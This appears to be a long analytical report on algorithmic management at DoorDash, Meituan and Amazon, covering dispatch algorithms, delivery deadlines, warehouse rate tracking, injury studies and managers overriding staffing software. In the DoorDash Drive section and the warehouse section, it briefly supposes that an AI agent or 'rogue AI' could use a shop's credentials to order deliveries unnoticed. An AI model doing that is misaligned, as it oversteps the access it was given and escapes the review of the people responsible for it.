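The program needs an estimate of how much faster deliveries get when DoorDash pays more. Past records are misleading because DoorDash adds peak pay when couriers are scarce, so higher pay coincides with slower deliveries. The engineers therefore ran an experiment on a small share of couriers, raising peak pay by a dollar for some and lowering it by a dollar for others so that the cuts paid for the increases. Critics accuse Uber of testing how little each driver will accept. DoorDash openly tested how couriers respond to pay, but the system built on that experiment sets peak pay by place and time rather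 than for each courier.

Feng and colleagues report that the joint system significantly improved delivery quality and lowered total cost in several controlled tests, but they publish no figures. DoorDash evidently relies heavily on such tests. In the talk *Last-mile Delivery Optimization in Production*, Teichgraeber, an engineer who works on DoorDash's assignment algorithms, recommends developing them through live experiments rather than the traditional approach of designing them offline first.

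### How outside software can request a courier

Through DoorDash Drive, a restaurant or shop can take an order on its own website instead of the DoorDash app and have its software request a courier. The software uses an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can send to another. It can first request a quote, which, according to DoorDash's *Drive API (2.1.2)*, confirms that DoorDash can make the delivery and gives the price. It then sends the delivery request, and DoorDash offers the job to its couriers.

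Developers can practise on a simulator, but live deliveries need approval from DoorDash's staff. DoorDash's *Get production access* sets out the steps:

1. The business asks for access, confirms its details, sets up a payment method and accepts the terms.
2. It books a video call of 30 minutes to an hour with DoorDash.
3. During the call it demonstrates a test delivery from start to finish. DoorDash's staff check the software's requests, what customers will see, what the business plans to deliver and how it plans to launch.
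4. If they approve, the business creates a production key, the credential that lets its software order real deliveries.

Passing the checklist doesn't guarantee approval. In August 2026, DoorDash's *Integration requirements* also said that production access was "currently restricted" and advised developers who had not finished their software to pause.

DoorDash's contract (2025) limits who can use Drive and for what. DoorDash offers the service to merchants, defined as restaurants, grocery stores and other businesses that sell products to consumers. It bills them monthly and gives them 15 days to pay. A merchant that allows couriers to leave orders at the door agrees in advance to accept DoorDash's own record of a completed delivery as conclusive proof. This record is the check of completion in the kettle example from the first section.

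DoorDash also publishes a list of things its couriers will not carry, including people, most live animals, weapons, explosives, stolen goods, recreational drugs, most hazardous materials and money. Alcohol, tobacco, prescription medicines, gift cards and single items over 60 pounds need written approval. DoorDash's terms require software companies that connect merchants to the service to hold those merchants to the same list.

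DoorDash relies partly on merchants to enforce its list of restricted items, making each business responsible for having "sufficient guardrails" against them. An ordinary delivery request must include an identifier, the pickup and drop-off addresses, and the customer's first name and phone number. Listing the contents is only recommended, unless the organization delivers restricted items such as alcohol. A business that lied about its goods could therefore leave out the contents, and a courier collecting a sealed bag would have little chance of noticing. If DoorDash finds out that a business has broken the rules, it can disable the business's credentials.

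Other ways of requesting a delivery have fewer requirements. An account holder with Uber's equivalent service can request deliveries after completing the setup and entering a valid credit card, according to Uber's instructions for developers. DoorDash also takes delivery requests from Meta's online marketplace, where private individuals sell to each other. DoorDash's *User Terms* for that service forbid users to impersonate anyone, use another person's account or send prohibited items.

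AI systems are beginning to use these routes. Merge's *Connect your AI Agents to DoorDash in minutes* advertises the software company's connector, which lets AI agents get quotes and create and cancel Drive deliveries. The company behind the agent would presumably still need DoorDash's approval. Consumer ordering has fewer steps. In January, DoorDash (2026) announced a feature that lets ChatGPT turn a recipe into a grocery cart, which the customer then reviews and pays for in DoorDash. In March, Chain Store Age's *DoorDash to pilot AI-enabled ordering in Google Gemini app* (2026) reported a planned test in which Google's Gemini could reorder a user's last meal while she used her phone for something else. TechCrunch's *Yes, you can now order DoorDash from the command line* describes a limited trial of a tool that lets developers and AI agents search stores, build carts and place orders by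 typing commands.

DoorDash still forbids much automated use that it hasn't approved. Its terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, ban using automated means to collect material from its services without written permission. Its terms for the merchant website set damages of $100 for each unauthorized API call.

DoorDash checks a business thoroughly when it applies to use Drive, but its published requirements do not mention a person reviewing each delivery after that. An AI agent running an approved shop's ordering system could use the shop's credentials to send a courier to an address, and the courier would have no obvious way to tell that an AI had placed the order. An agent could not easily get approved on its own, because somebody has to appear on the video call, explain the business and pay the invoices.

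### How often couriers refuse

DoorDash's engineers treat refusals as normal. Feng and colleagues note in a footnote that "assignment" is a misnomer, since couriers are free to decline any offer. Under DoorDash's agreement, couriers are independent contractors. DeepRed predicts refusals and tries to send each offer to a courier who is likely to want it, so a high acceptance rate would partly reflect accurate predictions of what couriers already want to do.

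DoorDash also rewards couriers who accept more orders. For years its Top Dasher programme required an acceptance rate of at least 70 percent, a high customer rating and a minimum number of deliveries. Couriers who qualified could start work whenever they liked, without reserving a time slot. The penalty for a low customer rating is harsher than the programme's penalty for refusing orders. Under DoorDash's access policy, a courier whose rating falls below the minimum can lose access to some opportunities or to the account itself.

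Some couriers decided the rewards weren't worth it. #DeclineNow, a Facebook group that two Pennsylvania couriers started in 2019, urged its members to turn down any delivery that paid less than $7. They reasoned that DoorDash would have to offer more for an order nobody wanted. Bloomberg reported in April 2021 that the group had about 40,000 members.

DoorDash had more than a million couriers by then, so the group made up only a few percent of them, and they were spread across the country. A campaign has to change the behaviour of most couriers in one area before customers notice much. If each courier has a 70 percent chance of accepting an offer, and they decide independently, the chance that three in a row will decline is under 3 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance of accepting, it is about 51 percent. A courier who joins can still avoid badly paid trips from the first day. The group's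 refusals were about money, as they had been at Uber.

Meituan has published a refusal rate for an unusual situation, the transfer of an order between couriers. When an order seems likely to go badly, for example because the kitchen is late, the system may try to move it to another courier. It sends a request to the current courier to give up the order, then one to the new courier to take it. If either declines, the order stays with the current courier. A courier can also request a transfer, in which case only the new courier has to agree. Liang and colleagues report a 30 percent decline rate for these requests in June 2022.

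We can infer little from that figure about how often Meituan's couriers refuse ordinary orders, but it shows that many of them disagree with the program when it prompts them. About 1 percent of all orders changed hands in this way, which would be some 600,000 a day at Meituan's volume. When couriers were scarce during the pandemic, the company stopped allowing what it called "irresponsible refusals".

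### How Meituan learns couriers' routes

Meituan began with human dispatchers, like the taxi office in the first section. It then used a program that assigned orders one at a time, and later one that assigned them in batches within each area. The current system, in use since 2019, assigns orders across a whole city every 30 seconds. It has to finish within 10 seconds, because by then the couriers have moved.

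A courier may have as many as five orders at lunchtime, so the program must predict her route to evaluate a new order. The company's early version looked for roughly the shortest route that met the deadlines, but its plans often failed because couriers took other routes. Some couriers prefer certain districts, for instance, which the formula did not include.

Meituan now uses inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which DiDi used for taxis, starts with a goal and looks for good decisions. The inverse method starts with people's decisions and estimates the goal that would explain them. Meituan describes each possible route $r$ by a list of features, $G(r)$, which cover distance, delivery time, complexity and the courier's preferences. The program gives the features weights, $\theta$, and adds them up to get a cost:

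$$g(r)=\theta\cdot G(r),\qquad P(r)=\frac{e^{-g(r)}}{\sum_{r'}e^{-g(r')}}.$$

The second formula turns the costs into probabilities, with the sum running over all the routes considered. If there are two routes with costs of 1 and 2, the courier has about a 73 percent chance of taking the first and a 27 percent chance of taking the second. If the records show that couriers in this position usually take the second route, training changes the weights until that route's cost falls. The program then plans routes with the new weights and compares those routes with the records again.

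At busy times the system plans more than 48 million routes a minute, because it has to try out each new order with many couriers. Another model learns which orders experienced couriers like to deliver together and suggests similar groups. Liang and colleagues added it after interviewing couriers and finding that they combined orders more flexibly than a rule based on nearby addresses would.

Meituan also has its own version of $w$, which changes during the day. Its staff start from past results and set a target for each objective, such as punctuality or short distances. In each round the program measures how far it has fallen short. If $\eta_t$ is the present weight on an objective, $\delta_t$ is the shortfall and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, the next weight is

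$$\eta_{t+1}=\gamma\,\max(\delta_t,0)+(1-\gamma)\,\eta_t.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the weight on punctuality is 1. A shortfall of 3 raises the weight to 1.4, so the next round of dispatch gives punctuality more priority. The program adjusts the weight automatically, but a manager who wants faster deliveries can raise the target, which tends to push the weight up all day. During the pandemic, Meituan's staff changed the objective itself, from delivering on time to getting the orders delivered at all.

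### What the system achieved

Liang and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2022, the average delivery time at Meituan fell by 20.96 percent and the average distance a courier travelled per order fell by 23.77 percent, from about 2 kilometres to 1.5. The number of orders a full-time courier delivered per day rose by more than 109 percent.

The paper credits the dispatch system with these gains, but comparing two years cannot separate its effect from other changes. Peak-season daily orders doubled over the same period, while the number of couriers grew by 32 percent. When a city has more orders, more of them start and end near each other, which shortens trips under almost any sensible dispatch system.

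The effects were much smaller in Meituan's controlled tests. A method that allows for late kitchens, tested in nine cities, cut the average distance by 1.20 percent and raised the on-time rate by 0.27 percentage points. The changing weights, tested in five cities, cut the distance by 0.92 percent and raised the on-time rate by 0.33 points. Each test covered only one part of the system. Many such improvements could add up, but it would take a lot of them to account for a fall of almost 24 percent.

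It is also unclear how much the couriers gained. The paper counts their extra deliveries as a benefit, and couriers do earn more if they make more deliveries at the same rate. But it gives no figures for their earnings, and it reports that the system saved Meituan about $0.64 million a day in payments to couriers, or roughly one cent per order. The paper gives no accident figures either, although the Chinese public had been arguing about accidents for more than three years when it appeared.

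### Time limits and dangerous riding

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published an investigation whose title translates as "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". It reported that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders lost pay for late deliveries, and they told the magazine that they sped, ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid this penalty.

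The magazine described a feedback loop in which riders broke traffic rules to meet deadlines, the system recorded fast deliveries, and those deliveries made shorter deadlines look realistic. Meituan's route-learning method could have a similar problem. A program that imitates couriers' routes will also learn their illegal shortcuts unless somebody removes them, and the four kinds of features in Meituan's paper do not include whether a route is legal.

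These riders could turn down an order if they thought its deadline was dangerous, but they would lose the income, and the next order came with a similar deadline. Many broke the law to meet the time limit, knowingly taking the risk for ordinary wages. This is a stronger kind of compliance than anything in the Uber studies.

Meituan replied the day after the article appeared. It promised riders eight minutes of leeway on deliveries, and said it would extend time limits or stop taking orders in bad weather. Ele.me, its main rival at the time, announced a button that would let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Many people objected that Ele.me was asking customers to fix a problem the company had created.

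In July 2021, seven Chinese government bodies told delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to set riders' targets. The platforms were to choose moderate targets for the number of orders and the on-time rate, and to relax time limits where appropriate. National rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also require companies that dispatch work by algorithm to protect workers' rights, including pay, rest and working hours. The instruction about moderate targets resembles an outside limit on $w$, but it included no specific number, so the companies kept considerable freedom in applying it.

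Meituan later said that it would phase out deductions for late delivery by the end of 2025. A longer deadline gives a rider more time on every trip, while ending the deductions reduces what a rider loses by missing the deadline in bad traffic. Neither change reduces the pressure to hurry created by paying riders per delivery, because a rider who finishes sooner can still take another order.

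## Amazon warehouses: software that sets each task and the pace

In Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers, where robots bring goods to the workers, software assigns a new task every few seconds. Workers aren't offered tasks to accept or decline, whereas a food courier who thinks a deadline is dangerous can turn down the order. The workers are hourly employees, and by starting a shift they in effect agree to whatever their station assigns them.

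### One item's path through the warehouse

When a customer orders a phone charger, at least four workers handle it. This account of their jobs comes mostly from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate's health and labor committee (HELP).

1. Stowing. Before the order, a worker takes the charger from a bin, turns, and places it in a tall storage container that sits on a robot. The software records its location.
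2. Picking. After the order, a robot brings the container to a picker, whose screen displays the item and the quantity. She finds the charger, scans it and puts it in a bin for the packers. The next container often arrives directly behind the first.
3. Packing. The order appears on a packer's screen. She collects the charger, scans it, and packs it in a box or loads it into a machine that seals it in an envelope.
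4. Sorting. At a delivery station, the last building before the customer's door, a worker scans the package and a light shows which of four levels to put it on.

The scan confirms that the worker has the right item. At many stations it also resets an on-screen timer that counts the seconds until the next scan. A former packer near St. Louis had a card from Amazon that listed every part of her job, from picking up an empty box to putting the full one on the conveyor, with a time in seconds for each. The times added up to 37 seconds, and she said this total applied whether the box held one item or thirty.

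Workers still decide how to bend and reach, and how to fit an awkward package into a nearly full bag, but software has begun to affect some of these decisions. In the US Department of Labor's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement*, which resolved a dispute over injuries, Amazon lists algorithms that direct workers to pick and stow products between shoulder and mid-thigh height. This should spare them some stooping and stretching.

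An Uber driver can decline a trip in the app, but a picker has no button for refusing an item, so her refusal appears in the records as a gap between scans. She also has less reason to refuse, because her task is the same whoever ordered the item and whatever they want it for. The commenter on Timothy B. Lee's essay guessed that warehouse staff would notice nothing if a rogue AI entered the orders. This seems plausible for ordinary goods, although nobody has tested it.

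### How scans produce a rate

Amazon uses three main measures of a worker's speed. The rate is the number of items she handles in an hour. Takt time, a term from manufacturing, is the time allowed for one task, which Amazon measures as the time between scans. Time off task is time in which the system records no work from her. The first two are closely related. If the rate is 300 items an hour, the time for each is

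$$\frac{3600\ \text{seconds}}{300\ \text{items}}=12\ \text{seconds}.$$

Here is an invented hour from a picker's records:

| Time | Items scanned | Average time between scans |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 10:30 | 150 | 12 seconds |
| 10:30 to 10:40 | 0 | no scans |
| 10:40 to 11:00 | 100 | 12 seconds |

She kept the required pace whenever she was working, but the ten-minute gap lowered her rate for the hour to 250 items, an average of 14.4 seconds each. To reach 300 with the same gap, she would have to handle each item in 10 seconds. The gap in her scans would look the same whether she had gone to the bathroom or the conveyor had broken down, so somebody has to enter a reason.

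A form that managers use to check on workers gives a stower's target as 250 items an hour and 12 seconds between scans, which leaves her ten minutes an hour for everything else. Another worker told the Senate HELP Committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less over his whole shift, including time spent in the bathroom or waiting for a machine to restart.

Amazon has changed how it counts gaps in work. In 2020, it counted time off task once five minutes had passed between scans. By 2024, it was using a separate category, "unknown idle time", for workers who were logged in but inactive, or logged out for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. More than an hour of this in a shift counted as time off task.

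Workers reported rates of up to 350 items an hour for stowing, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small packages. At 600 an hour, a worker has six seconds per package and seals 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Amazon has repeatedly denied having fixed quotas, although in a 2020 letter to members of Congress it described "target performance expectations". The disagreement is partly about the word "fixed", since the targets vary between buildings and jobs and over time, but workers can still get a warning for falling too far behind.

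Some stations also have games that advance as the worker scans. According to an internal Amazon system, people who play become 20 percent more productive over time. One Canadian worker said most of his colleagues left the games on the start screen.

### ADAPT and the route to dismissal

ADAPT is Amazon's system for monitoring productivity and performance. According to internal documents from Canada described in PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*, Amazon sets the expected level at the point that 75 percent of workers reach or exceed. The other 25 percent miss the target. If everyone speeds up, the target rises the next time Amazon sets it, and about a quarter of workers still miss it.

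One worker told PressProgress that often only one or two people hit the target, which doesn't fit this formula. The target he heard may have been higher than the official one. His trainer told him to try for 300 or 350 items an hour and said the rate was 400, and he later heard that it was 450. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, described an Amazon worker in Britain who didn't know how her rate was calculated but knew that missing it could bring coaching or a "negative ADAPT".

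According to the Canadian documents, workers who rank in the lowest 5 percent for quality can receive written warnings, and dismissal can follow the third and final one. Amazon's lawyers described a similar rule for speed to the Senate HELP Committee in September 2024. Each week, they said, the company compares workers who do the same job in the same building and may discipline the slowest 5 percent.

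Among 200 pickers, ten are always in the slowest 5 percent, however fast all 200 work. In 2020, Amazon also limited automatic warnings to people working at half the expected rate or less. With a target of 300, a picker who managed 160 would not have received an automatic warning, even if she was the slowest in the building. The committee could not establish whether this condition, which makes the rule much less harsh, still applied in 2024.

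Amazon has given conflicting accounts of whether its system fires warehouse workers automatically. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) reported on a letter in which a company lawyer wrote that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one facility between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity quotas. In a passage quoted by Digital Trends, the letter described a system that "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity" without input from supervisors. Amazon later said that its lawyer had been wrong about automatic firing, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* notes that the company also claimed supervisors could override the process.

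Both accounts may be partly right, because software can generate a warning that a manager is free to stop. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021), a New York Times investigation of Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, gives the fullest description of the managers' role. Software measured the workers, identified those who had fallen behind and sent reports to managers, who might each oversee as many as 100 people. Time off task counted against the worker by default. Managers had to ask what had happened and enter any excuse they considered legitimate, such as a broken machine.

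In December 2023, software at an Amazon warehouse in Washington state recorded 48 minutes of unknown idle time for one worker, according to a company spreadsheet. The worker said he had gone to the bathroom several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34. The manager made the final decision, but the software had flagged the worker for questioning, and he had to account for his time.

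The software also assigns work to managers. At several warehouses, it listed the daily checks they had to make on their slowest workers. On one form, managers had to note whether a worker took less than a second to read the screen. A manager told the committee that she was uncomfortable pressing people who might just be having a bad day, but her bosses judged her partly on whether she completed these checks.

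Amazon said in September 2024 that it can discipline entry-level fulfillment center workers over their speed once they have worked 160 hours, in weeks when they spend at least five hours on an eligible job. Since June 2021, the company has also said that it cannot fire anyone for a single bad day of time off task. It announced this change after The New York Times asked about Dayana Santos, who lost her job after spending part of an afternoon looking for a free station. In 2026, some of Amazon's buildings are also covered by state laws that require warehouse employers to disclose their quotas.

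### Fear, absence and quitting

An Amazon spokeswoman told The New York Times that working too slowly and time off task accounted for less than 1 percent of terminations in 2019. That could still be thousands of people if the figure includes everyone who quit, because about 650,000 workers, equivalent to Amazon's whole workforce, left and were replaced that year.

A warning system can influence workers who never receive a warning. Under guidelines at JFK8, managers were to address only the worst case of time off task in each department on each shift, while making sure that everyone knew they were checking. Some workers recorded their day minute by minute in a notebook in case they had to defend themselves. When Amazon suspended firings for low productivity early in the pandemic, it initially told managers to tell workers only by word of mouth. The stations still displayed rates, and many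 workers didn't learn of the change until that summer.

Paul Stroup, who led corporate teams studying Amazon's warehouse workers, said one team found in experiments that prodding workers did not raise productivity enough to justify the anxiety it caused. The team joked that giving a worker $5 would probably do more.

Warehouse workers can refuse on a larger scale by staying home. In the spring of 2020, almost a third of Amazon's 500,000 American workers did so. Trucks sat outside warehouses with nobody to unload them, and some customers faced waits of a month. Software could not direct workers who weren't there, so Amazon offered two dollars more an hour, double pay for overtime and unlimited unpaid leave. By May it was running at nearly full capacity again.

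Quitting is more common and causes less disruption. Before the pandemic, Amazon lost about 3 percent of its hourly workers each week, or roughly 150 percent a year. It replaced them largely through online screening, with little or no conversation. If someone replaces her, a worker who quits affects the warehouse about as much as a driver who declines a trip affects Uber. Several current and former executives feared that Amazon would eventually run out of applicants.

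### Injuries and the dispute over pace

The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses had 6.54 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, the latest year in its analysis. Recordable injuries are those that need more than first aid or keep someone from doing their normal job. The average for all American warehouses, including Amazon's, was 4.8. Amazon's rate was nearly double that of warehouses run by other companies.

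Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 workers, whose average was 5.4. In its reply to the committee, which Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards* dates to December 16, 2024, Amazon argued that its own buildings in this comparison average 1,400 employees. The committee objected that only 40 percent of them have 1,000 or more. Both numbers can be correct, because a few very large buildings can raise the average. A bigger problem is that Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the comparison group consists mostly of its own workers.

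Amazon also pointed out that its courier and delivery operations, which involve different work from its warehouses, had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers, below the industry average of 9.7. Its warehouse rate has also fallen, from 9.01 in 2019. The committee noted that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24 percent higher than in 2017. Between 2017 and 2023, the rate fell by only about 10 percent.

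Amazon itself studied whether pace causes the injuries, which these averages cannot show. Its study, Project Soteria, began in 2020 after the company's injury rate unexpectedly fell by 40 percent early in the pandemic. The team analyzed the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, using 42 variables. It found that injury risk rose with the rate of work, and that at some facilities a worker's risk doubled after a first warning for slowness. The team recommended keeping the pause on disciplining workers for slowness and giving workers more time off. Amazon's leaders rejected both ideas and asked for measures that would not reduce productivity.

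Soteria later proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container reached a worker. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to review the data. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury, nearly the opposite of Soteria's conclusion. People who handled 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who handled 100, which Core AI suggested might reflect differences in workers' "frailty". Amazon dropped the trial of the gaps.

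But Core AI could not follow individuals over time. If a worker hurts her shoulder, slows down and then reports the injury, she appears in the data as a slow worker who got hurt. A Pennsylvania worker who injured his shoulder told the committee that he had gone from 212 picks an hour to 55. The team also had no data on the rates Amazon expected, so it couldn't test whether a high target makes people rush. Late reporting may also affect Soteria's result on warnings, since a worker in pain might slow down and get a warning before reporting the injury. Amazon also changed its leave policy and its monitoring at about the same time during the pandemic, so it is hard to isolate the effect of either.

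An Amazon spokeswoman said Core AI had determined that Soteria's findings "weren't valid", according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. She added that the studies had come up in a Washington state safety case, in which a judge ruled for Amazon in July 2024. Regulators were appealing the ruling. However, Core AI examined only the proposal to slow the robots, not the recommendations on discipline and time off. It did its review in 2022, two years after Amazon had rejected them for other reasons.

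A third study, Project Elderwand, concluded that a picker should handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, about 216 an hour, to limit the risk of back injury. The average was 2,398. The team proposed that the software track each worker and pause assignments to anyone on course to exceed the limit. After a small trial, Amazon said the tool could not enforce the limit for technical reasons and abandoned the plan, although it could have lowered the expected rate instead.

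The benefit of such a limit is uncertain. The committee reports that it would reduce the risk of muscle and joint disorders by an estimated 19.1 percent, but the number of items would fall by exactly the same percentage. The study also estimated that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. If that holds across the range, cutting 458 items would reduce the risk by only 3 or 4 percent.

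The committee's report has its own limits. The staff worked for a chairman, Bernie Sanders, who has long criticized Amazon, and they relied heavily on workers who volunteered their stories. Amazon had complained that their interim report used outdated data and "unverified anecdotes". But Amazon produced only 285 documents in eighteen months and withheld the data behind Soteria and Core AI, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis to resolve the dispute.

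The federal case ended in a compromise in December 2024. The US Department of Labor had cited ten Amazon sites over physical strain. It withdrew the citations at nine and raised the penalty at the tenth, a warehouse in Waukegan, Illinois, from $15,625 to $145,000. The new penalty was most of the $169,644 originally proposed for all ten sites. The remaining citation was for not sufficiently applying Amazon's own lifting rules to the sorting of televisions.

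Amazon also agreed to company-wide duties, such as training workers and assessing the risks of physical strain at each site every year. Many of these duties require Amazon to "continue" what it was already doing. This supports its claim that it had a safety program, but also means that the agreement changed less than it might have. None of the duties limits anyone's work rate. They last two years, until December 2026, although either side could end them early after the first year.

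### Automated orders that nobody intended

In September 2020, Amazon emailed Alberto Castillo, a night worker at the JFK8 warehouse, about his return to work on October 1. He had caught the coronavirus that spring and suffered severe brain damage, and his doctors had said he would never work again. His wife had been telling Amazon about his condition for months. His disability payments had stopped for ten weeks because the documents she sent never reached his case manager.

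The New York Times reported several cases in which Amazon's leave and attendance systems gave instructions that made no sense. When leave requests overwhelmed the system during the pandemic, it sent many workers job-abandonment notices, and human resources staff hurried to stop the dismissals. Dan Cavagnaro, who was trying to return from leave, couldn't reach anyone who could help. The attendance system recorded him as absent, and he lost his job. He wrote "I WISH TO REMAIN EMPLOYED WITH AMAZON" in his last email, which nobody answered.

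A human resources employee told the Senate HELP Committee how such mistakes could happen. The software sometimes counted approved medical leave as unapproved absence, so a worker recovering from surgery could appear to owe the company a huge number of hours. Before Amazon automated the process, she checked a list every day and removed the people she knew were on leave. The automated system was supposed to message workers, asking them to call a central number. Some ignored the message or never received it, and they could then be dismissed without a person making the decision.

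Amazon acknowledged some wrongful dismissals and lost benefits but would not say how many people they had affected. Its spokeswoman suggested that the cases were outliers, and its head of warehouse human resources said that "98 percent of everything's going great". He conceded that the company had relied too much on technology to manage workers. Amazon offered Cavagnaro his job back after the newspaper asked about him.

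One error instead let a fired worker keep her job. Amazon fired Thalia Morales, a worker at JFK8, after she shouted at a cleaner over a closed bathroom, and told her that she could never reapply. Soon afterwards, the company's app alerted her that she was missing work. Her dismissal had not gone through properly, and no manager had decided to take her back. She went in nervously, completed her shift, and was still working there when the newspaper published its account in 2021.

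## When people overrule the software: Amazon's managers and Alibaba's packers

Amazon also uses software to calculate how many people each part of a warehouse needs. A manager can override the program, usually because she thinks it has made a mistake. Unlike an Uber driver who declines a trip, which affects only her own work, a manager who overrides the program changes the work of dozens of other people.

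### AutoFlow at the BFI4 warehouse

BFI4, Amazon's robotic warehouse in Kent, Washington, had about 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers in 2021. Amazon's managers once used a spreadsheet and their own judgment to decide how many people to put at each station. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the company began flying its spreadsheet experts to Seattle in about 2014, and engineers there turned the experts' methods into a program called AutoFlow. David Glick, the executive who oversaw its early development, recalled that it would recommend putting half an employee at one station and half at another. The engineers had apparently not required it to assign a whole number of people to each station.

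In the spring of 2019, Amazon's executives told the managers at BFI4 to rely on AutoFlow, which refreshed its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could still override it if they saw something going wrong, but the executives mostly wanted them to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, described the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He believed his team would do better than the software, and he found the instruction hard to accept.

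He may well have been right at first. AutoFlow moved workers to new stations after modest changes in demand, then moved them back a couple of hours later, wasting time on both moves. Bloomberg Businessweek reports, without giving figures, that the program got better. Shobe was the building's general manager by the time he spoke to the magazine, so he wasn't an independent judge.

Still, Amazon had a good reason to want its managers to follow bad recommendations for a while. Suppose AutoFlow recommends 20 packers for the next 15 minutes, but the manager keeps 25 and every order leaves on time. The engineers can't tell from the records whether 20 would have been enough. If the manager uses 20 and orders pile up, the engineers know the recommendation was too low.

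Amazon also moved some of the troubleshooting for AutoFlow from the warehouse floor to an office in Tempe, Arizona, where each employee could monitor several warehouses.

### The staffing software of 2026

Seven years later, Amazon was still trying to get managers to follow its staffing programs. Business Insider published two articles about this in June and July 2026, based on internal planning documents and Slack messages. The articles describe DOPLERS, which calculates how many people each area needs, and Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends moving workers between areas during a shift. The second program recalculates staffing about every three minutes, five times as often as AutoFlow did at BFI4.

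The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. That is about $28 per hour saved, and the hours equal the work of roughly 3,500 full-time employees. The pilot began with loading packages into outbound carts. Amazon hoped to extend it to all its robotic fulfillment centers in North America during 2026.

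Many of the managers in the pilot did not cooperate. According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a long account of the July article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, managers ignored recommendations, asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls, and found ways around them. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, which required managers to follow the program, one manager asked the company to turn it off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it.

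The managers gave several reasons:

- The program reacted to a brief dip in package volume by recommending fewer people, though the volume might soon recover.
- It took workers away from areas that urgently needed them.
- It stopped managers from giving idle workers something else to do.
- While different systems synchronized, some workers couldn't receive new tasks.
- Automated staffing changes left packages circulating through the building instead of going through the first time.

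Another manager asked whether the program took into account that Henry, who is six foot three and 250 pounds, is much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds.

Some managers also overruled the software to keep extra people in their own areas and protect their output, even if another part of the building needed those people more. Amazon's documents describe warehouses that had too many staff, used loopholes, or edited time records to hide hours. A program that receives false hours will base its next staffing plan on them, so a hidden override can make later recommendations worse.

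Amazon concluded that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even its best models. It planned to track overrides more closely and limit how far managers could depart from the program. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to a planning document quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026).

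Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July article was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It added that the Slack channel included only a few managers and existed to collect criticism during the pilot, and it called the projected savings hypothetical.

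The point about the Slack channel is fair, since people who join a channel for reporting problems will mostly report problems. But Amazon's own documents described the excess staff, the hidden hours and the goal of reducing manual changes. Amazon's statement that managers make the final decisions may be true of the pilot and still conflict with its plans for later. The documents show that managers overrode the software often enough to worry Amazon, but neither IT之家 nor Shopifreaks gives the share of recommendations they rejected.

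### What a manager can see

An invented example shows how the same override can be useful or wasteful. A loading area normally receives 600 packages an hour, and each worker can handle 100, so it needs six people. In one three-minute period, 20 packages arrive instead of the usual 30. The program calculates a rate of 400 an hour and recommends moving two workers to another area, a four-minute walk away.

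The manager can see a late truck backing up to the building. If she keeps all six workers, two may stand idle for three minutes. If she follows the recommendation, those two spend eight minutes walking there and back while packages from the truck pile up. Moving them makes sense only if the lull lasts longer than eight minutes, and she knows from seeing the truck that it won't.

Now suppose she keeps two extra people every day, whether or not a truck is coming. Over a ten-hour shift, this takes up 20 hours of labor that another area could have used. From the office in Tempe, this override would look much the same as the useful one unless she recorded her reason.

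A recent experiment supports the manager who asked about Henry and Henrietta. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly gave its analysts lists of cases compiled by either a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The managers had been using their discretion to match cases, which the algorithm did not reproduce. These were office workers, so the number may not carry over to a warehouse, but the Amazon manager described the same problem.

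In the same experiment, the researchers also randomly added completion dates to some of the analysts' cases. These dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, even though they were only suggestions.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, found that managers could improve on a program's forecasts when it had little past data or when conditions were very uncertain, but could make the forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. An Amazon manager who knows about a late truck resembles the managers who improved the forecasts, while one who hoards staff to protect her own numbers resembles those who made them worse. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment with a system that recommends when shops should restock, found that store managers repeatedly delayed orders the system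 recommended and rushed to place orders it did not.

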